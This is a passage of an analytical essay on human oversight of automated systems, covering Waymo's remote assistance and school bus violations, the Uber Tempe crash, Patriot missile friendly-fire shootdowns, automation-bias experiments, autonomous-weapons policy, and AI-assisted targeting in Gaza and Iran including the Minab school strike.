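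The Austin school district had by then counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times. The regulator emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who notes that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The January incident happened after the correction, and another followed two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

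Many of the Austin cases came to light because the district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms. The cameras provide an independent record of whether the signals were on, which Waymo's own log of questions and answers cannot provide. Koopman suggests that in Atlanta, where reports depended on witnesses, a robotaxi's violation came to light only if someone saw it happen.

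### The Markey report and the rules since

Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. No company would say how often its cars need human help. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, who made up about half its remote workforce, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no American licence. Delays varied widely. Markey also questioned the companies' assurances about dangerous advice, citing the Austin school bus case.

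The shortest reported one-way delay was May Mobility's, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, and the longest was the 300 milliseconds that Motional's images took to reach its agents. Tesla, whose operators can drive the car remotely, gave no figure. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Overseas staffing is a reasonable concern for security and training, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan.

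On the day of publication, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry. It also promised a bill covering delays, reporting, and the location and qualifications of operators. Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December 2026.

States and cities have acted sooner. When Markey began his inquiry, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California has since passed a law that sets requirements for remote drivers and local support staff from 2028, and fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set a ratio of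 operators to vehicles and require a driving licence (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, 2026). A fixed ratio would be easy to enforce, but the right number depends on how often the cars send requests, which the companies keep secret.

Some governments treat remote driving separately. Germany has allowed it on public roads in approved areas since December 2025, under a five-year trial regulation. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the British government in 2023 to ban remote driving from overseas. It also advised that remote drivers should not face prosecution for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

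### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the Austin incidents. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The agency's recommendations will not be binding.

The regulator, which can require recalls, closed its earlier evaluation and in November 2026 opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations the regulator identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but police and schools can issue citations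 only for violations they learn of, and the schools were closed for part of that time.

The regulator has not said how many of the later violations followed an agent's answer. If several did, correcting the software's predictions of a bus's movements would not have prevented them. Waymo would also have to change the questions, the images or the rule for acting on a "No".

Waymo says its cars were already better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly calculates that they were perhaps ten times worse. The two may be comparing different things. Neither view conflicts with Waymo's claim of 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury over its first 127 million driverless miles, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and worse at one uncommon task.

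### Tempe and the nearest operator

Uber tested the opposite arrangement, in which a person on board had to notice the software's mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking to limit false alarms.

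The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

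Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and neglected it. But Uber designed the job, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited in 1983 gave good reason to expect that some people doing it would stop watching.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that an operator with little control over a failure can similarly absorb the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts emphasised operators' mistakes over the systems that had shaped those mistakes.

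An operator with no real choice may not feel to blame, even if others blame them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and a simulated AI left participants all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants with only one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

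The restriction made decisions safer only when it left participants a single option. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The experiment measured how responsible people felt in an online simulation, so it cannot show whom a court or an employer would blame. But it suggests that a company could give an operator two buttons and make them feel responsible without giving them enough information to choose well.

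The NTSB has not named the agent in Novi, who had a similarly narrow choice. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. That may be the right response if the agent was careless, but if the question was ambiguous or the images were poor, the next agent will face the same problem.

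## The Patriot missile system: approving a launch or only vetoing it

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The crew can set it to fire only when an operator orders a launch, or to fire unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard.

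### From radar track to launch

The radar follows each object as a "track" with a position, speed and heading. A computer compares the track with stored flight profiles and labels it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The battery also sends an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. Missiles don't answer, so the lack of a reply counts towards labelling a track as hostile.

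After launch, the interceptor flies towards a meeting point the computer has calculated. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the battery can correct the interceptor's course by radio, and that the interceptor's own radar tracks the target at the end of the flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the approval setting semi-automatic mode and the veto setting automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer.

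Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war.

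### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The IFF challenge got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

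The board found faults in almost everything that led up to that minute. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Patriot could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

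The Army had taught its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crews had practised on generic threats and had little training in spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how much control the crew had over the launch. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, citing an Army report, writes that in both shootings operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The Ministry of Defence says the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and launched the missile. The British account is probably the better guide, because it is more specific to the Tornado and draws on witnesses. If it is right, the crew did approve this launch, but they had almost nothing to judge it by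 except the computer's label and an unanswered challenge, both of which suggested a threat.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added an approval step to a system set up to let operators veto launches.

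On 2 April radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot labelled a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor reached the area, it switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

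The order to get ready had become the order to fire, and the person giving it either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm this restriction would have done.

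### Why the crews trusted it

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about a lack of vigilance and an "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email he described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

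Hawley puts most of the blame on the Army. After 1991 it had assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and cut their training, reasoning that a more automated system needs less skill. Hawley argues that it needs more, because operators have to understand how the computer chooses its labels in order to notice a wrong one. Crews trained largely on drills with a set procedure and could go on duty once they had completed them, with little practice in questioning the labels. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems without defining it, and Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

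Hawley has an interest in this account, since he had warned the Army and it had ignored him. But he gave the warning in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's own inquiry told him he had predicted everything that happened. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the problem further back, to flawed software development and procurement. These contributed to military accidents in three of the paper's four cases, including the shootings, and better software helped in the fourth. The two explanations are compatible, since better criteria might have kept the system from labeling the Tornado a missile, and better training might have led the crew to doubt the label.

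The Army later accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, training was not much longer than before and crews still moved on before they became proficient. He also reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

People can also reject a machine's correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing away. A better display might have prevented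 that error without giving the machine more authority.

### When missiles arrive faster than people can decide

Hawley still supports automatic engagement against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together. Suppose Patriot identifies twelve incoming missiles that will land in a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, so can judge only six. If launches need approval, the other six missiles land. If the operator can only veto launches, Patriot fires at those six too, even if one is actually an aircraft.

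So the choice between approval and veto settles what happens to the cases nobody has time to check. Let *p* be the probability that such a track is a real missile, *M* the harm if a missile gets through, and *A* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If interceptors always hit, firing by default does less harm when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a missile getting through would do as much harm as firing by mistake, Patriot should fire when the probability *p* that the target is a missile exceeds 50%. If the missile would do only a quarter as much harm as firing by mistake, *p* has to exceed 80%.

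Hawley counts two shootings of friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war, so about 82% of its engagements were correct. But that average combines very different situations. A steeply falling object during a known barrage is probably a missile. A track classified as an anti-radiation missile on a return route to a coalition air base is much less likely to be one, especially under classification criteria that the RAF board considered far too broad. It would make sense to let the system fire on the first kind of track unless the operator vetoes the launch, and to require the operator's approval for the second. This would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. The operator also needs to know which rule applies at that moment.

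### Experiments with approval and veto

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested advice for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The experiment compared advice with no advice, although it is sometimes taken as a test of approval against veto. Sixty-four engineering students had to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target, using a printed table of missiles, targets and times. Each did one trial with the table alone and one with added symbols that ranked three possible missiles. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

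Students decided significantly faster with the rankings, but were not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). That fits automation bias, although the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. In their next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain kept the computer's list of usable missiles but removed the recommendation.

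Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested a veto in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. One person supervised four simulated armed drones that had to hit scheduled targets, while messages changed the plan. In three versions, the operator had to arm and fire each drone's weapons. They showed the schedule as a table of text, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested delays. In the fourth version, the computer armed and fired by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had up to 30 seconds' notice to veto.

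Operators with the veto did best on several measures of performance, but their drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Both results are to be expected, because the computer fired unless the operator stopped it. It never missed a firing window because the operator was busy, but it also fired when a busy operator had failed to notice that a target was now off limits. The version with suggestions performed worst, because operators tried to perfect the whole schedule, which took up time they needed for making decisions, and they fell behind.

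### Identifying aircraft with human or AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to Patriot's. The study recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wing and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds.

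After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The advice was randomly right or wrong. It came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answers. Overall, people changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice.

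Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Using familiarity scores alone, the predicted chance rose from 19% to 29% before falling to 22%.

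The top end of this curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many had good reason to listen to someone else. Sensibly, people who got every practice round right changed their answers less often after AI advice (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

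### What lay subjects can show about crews

A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin gives some reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public in their original experiment because fairly junior personnel do this work, and they saw no reason to expect a difference. In 2025 the three ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

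The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that on the easier rounds cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. The matched public sample hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

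Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading. They count 1,592 trials for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

The comparison cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more common. Experiments with lay subjects are useful for testing whether a change in the display or the description of an adviser affects people's choices, but they are a poor way to estimate how often a trained crew will make a mistake. The cadets were not a Patriot crew, and no participant had spent a quiet night at a console, believed a missile was coming to kill them, or served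 under commanders who expected them to trust the system. The 2003 crews had more training than anyone in these studies, including training to trust the system's label.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. They classify weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | The operator's part | Patriot |
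|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets | Semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself | Automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon, which then needs no further input | No equivalent |

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every class of weapon. It does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the systems used for bombing in Gaza and Iran, unless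 the software is part of a weapon.

Developers must also test weapons under realistic conditions, and operators must have training and a display that makes the system's status clear. Such a display might have shown a battalion in 2003 that its batteries were in automatic mode. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or ships against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt from this review. The exemption covers Patriot's main use of automatic mode.

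Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still cited the 2023 version as the policy in force.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts was working on elements of a possible agreement to present to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but had not decided whether the agreement would be binding. Its draft would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit others. According to Kahn and colleagues, the May 2025 version also included a request that states detect and reduce automation bias.

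More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, support a binding rule. So do the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General, who jointly called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. Supporters argue that people should not delegate decisions to kill and that voluntary principles will not hold once rivals begin to automate. Russia says existing law is enough, India considers a treaty premature, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments. China supports a ban, but only on a class of weapons defined so narrowly that it would include few real ones.

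The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution in 2025. A majority could start negotiations outside the Geneva process, as states did for landmines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay away. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

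Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might change little for Patriot. The Red Cross wants to ban those that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest to suitable targets and places, supervised by a person who can step in. A Patriot battery defending against ballistic missiles in automatic mode, with its crew supervising, could meet those conditions, although the unit that shot down the F/A-18 was also supervised and in automatic mode.

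## AI-recommended bombing targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States in Iran from February 2026, used software that proposed bombing targets for people to approve. Such software fires nothing itself, so the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover it. An air force attacking fixed buildings usually chooses when to start, so its staff can check targets for weeks beforehand, whereas a Patriot crew has to decide quickly because the missile is already in the air. In both wars, it is doubtful whether the people who approved the strikes could have recognised a wrong target.

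### From data to strike

A bombing target usually passes through six steps:

1. Satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants supply information about a place or a person.
2. An analyst enters it in a database, with a location and a label such as "naval facility".
3. Officers or software nominate entries for attack and rank them.
4. Other staff vet the nominations by checking the intelligence behind them.
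5. A military lawyer considers whether the target is lawful and whether the attack would do excessive harm to civilians.
6. A commander approves the strike, and planners assign a weapon.

Everyone after the second step works largely from the database entry. If the entry labels a target a "naval facility", for example, the lawyer gives advice about a naval facility.

Under American doctrine, targeting officers must confirm what a site is used for now and may not simply accept an inherited label, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. But a separate process for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting.

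### Lavender

Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on known members, and it looked for people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often.

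Somebody has to set the threshold score above which a person counts as a target. The officers said this threshold varied and was lower on days when commanders wanted more targets. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the added names will probably include more mistakes than those already on the list.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers use the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were misidentified. The true number could be higher. One officer complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked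 the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civil defence workers as correctly identified.

Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. That check can catch a mistake only when the software has marked a woman, so even a conscientious officer would almost never reject a man it had wrongly marked. One officer told Abraham he had "zero added value as a human". A mistake could also kill other people, because the army often bombed marked men at home, and two officers said the rules early in the war allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

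The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Its denial is hard to accept in full. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which The Guardian later reported, the head of the AI centre in the army's signals intelligence unit described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and then applied a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The reported 20-second review time and 10% error rate are less certain, because they come from a few officers and no outside body has been able to test them.

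### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use during the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and the survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

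Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the passengers are a threat. People made that judgment, as they had in Uruzgan without any software.

The American data company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can go from a target to a plan of attack in minutes instead of hours or days. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and rank ways to hit them by the fuel and munitions needed. Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and because they measure how well Maven finds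 things in images, they are less relevant to a building that has been in a database for more than ten years.

Accounts conflict on what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Albergotti's sources describe a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents whose contents Maven then used. Albergotti's version is more specific about which component did what, and a reporter could easily credit the model with the whole system's output. But his sources include people close to the military and to Palantir, who have reasons to play down the AI's role.

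"Suggesting a target" can also mean either discovering a site that nobody had listed or moving an existing entry up a list for attack. If Maven did the second for most of the fixed sites in Iran, it may have recommended a thousand targets without finding any of them.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, in southern Iran, on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base as one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had painted walls, a sports field and years of material online. In an image from 1 December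 2025, Amnesty International (2026) could make out people in front of the building.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. During lessons that morning, three missiles hit the school compound in quick succession. Just Security identifies them as Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents. The second missile hit that room. Investigators have not said publicly whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles or whether planners had committed all three in advance, in which case the only approval came before the first launch.

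Counts of the dead vary with the source and the date:

- In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175 people.
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab.
- Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, sets this beside an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

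The September counts are lower and more detailed than most earlier counts, and probably more accurate. American newspapers still generally use 156.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That American forces aimed at the building fits the theory that they believed it was military. Before the mission reported, Just Security considered a war crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to have known the building was a school. It regarded the failure to check as a separate breach of the laws of war, and considered a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic.

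### What the unpublished inquiry reportedly found

The site's history is public, but most reporting on events inside the American targeting system comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

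According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting its database entry. Central Command officers then reportedly took the building's coordinates from that outdated entry.

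According to The New Arab, CNN's three sources also said that the platform used to develop targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". This is the most damaging allegation, because it would mean officials knew the information might be wrong. It is also among the hardest to verify from outside.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. It would therefore date from about 2019, by which time the fence was at least three years old and the play area was visible on Google Earth, so it should have shown a school. This weakens the simplest explanation, that the imagery predated the school. Either nobody checked the imagery for signs of a school, or whoever did accepted the label.

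In 2019, the analyst knew the building had changed but could not have known that anyone would attack it. The officers preparing the attack in 2026 knew the coordinates but apparently didn't know about the note. No one person seems to have known both that the building had changed and that it would be attacked, so the strike appears to fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

### Bad records, AI or haste

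Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of human analysts who compile lists of fixed targets over decades, saying they had missed or failed to record the change. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Other accounts attribute a larger role to AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials describing the inquiry to Bloomberg cited outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In March, however, officials had said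 an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the error.

These explanations mostly concern different stages. The bad record explains where the mistake came from, and the evidence for it is strongest because satellite images support it without relying on any official's account. Haste and reliance on AI would explain why nobody caught the mistake. Just Security suggests that software could have made matters worse by passing on an old label "with a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who opens a database entry from 2013 can see that it is old, but the same entry looks like recent analysis when it appears at the top of a ranked list beside a proposed weapon.

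A person very likely approved the strike that destroyed the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. If he is right, having a human in the loop did not prevent the strike.

The available figures cannot show how often people rejected Maven's suggestions. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000. These similar totals don't establish that people approved every suggestion, because the strikes include Israel's and reporters may have used one figure for both the suggestions and the strikes.

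### Why another reviewer of the same record adds little

In the earlier example, 50 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and a reviewer caught 15 of them. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are visible on the reviewer's screen, such as coordinates that fall in a field. The other 25 come from outdated database entries, and the screen shows only what is in the database. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the first kind and none of the second. The table shows the effect of adding more reviewers with the same screen, and then a check against new satellite images that catches 60% of the outdated entries.

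| Checks | Visible errors caught | Outdated entries caught | Total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Two reviewers, same screen | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Three reviewers, same screen | 23.4 | 0 | 23.4 |
| One reviewer and new images | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Adding more reviewers who see the same screen cannot raise the number caught above 25 of the errors. In general, if *r* is the share of errors that come from information the machine and the reviewer have in common, and nothing else on the screen reveals those errors, then *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, is at most 1 − *r*. More time, better training or more courage brings reviewers closer to that limit but does not raise it.

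The table overstates how much the second and third reviewers add, because it assumes that each has a fresh 60% chance of catching what the others missed. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things, and knowing that a colleague has already approved a target gives them a reason to check it less carefully. The same problems usually apply to a lawyer's review. Just Security notes that a legal review that relied on the outdated classification would not have uncovered the error at Minab.

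An independent check depends more on using a separate source of information than on whether a person or a machine makes it. A program that compared the coordinates with a public map could have detected the school, but a general who read only the same entry as everyone else could not have.

### Minutes per target

Central Command's staffing is not public, but if 20 people reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets, each working one 12-hour shift without breaks, they would have 14,400 minutes in total.

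| Arrangement | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One of the 20 looks at each target | 14.4 minutes |
| Three of the 20 look at each target in turn | 4.8 minutes per person |
| One commander approves all 1,000 in a shift | 43 seconds |

Forty-three seconds is about twice as long as the Israeli officers described. A commander can sensibly approve a target that quickly if others have already checked it, but the approval is then only as reliable as their checks.

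Finding the school by opening a recent satellite image and searching for the address online might have taken ten minutes. Checking 1,000 targets this way would take 167 hours, or two people working 12-hour days for a week. The United States chose the date of the attack, and commercial images from the previous December were available. O'Connor counts 13,000 targets over the first month, and checking them all would have needed about six people working 12-hour days.

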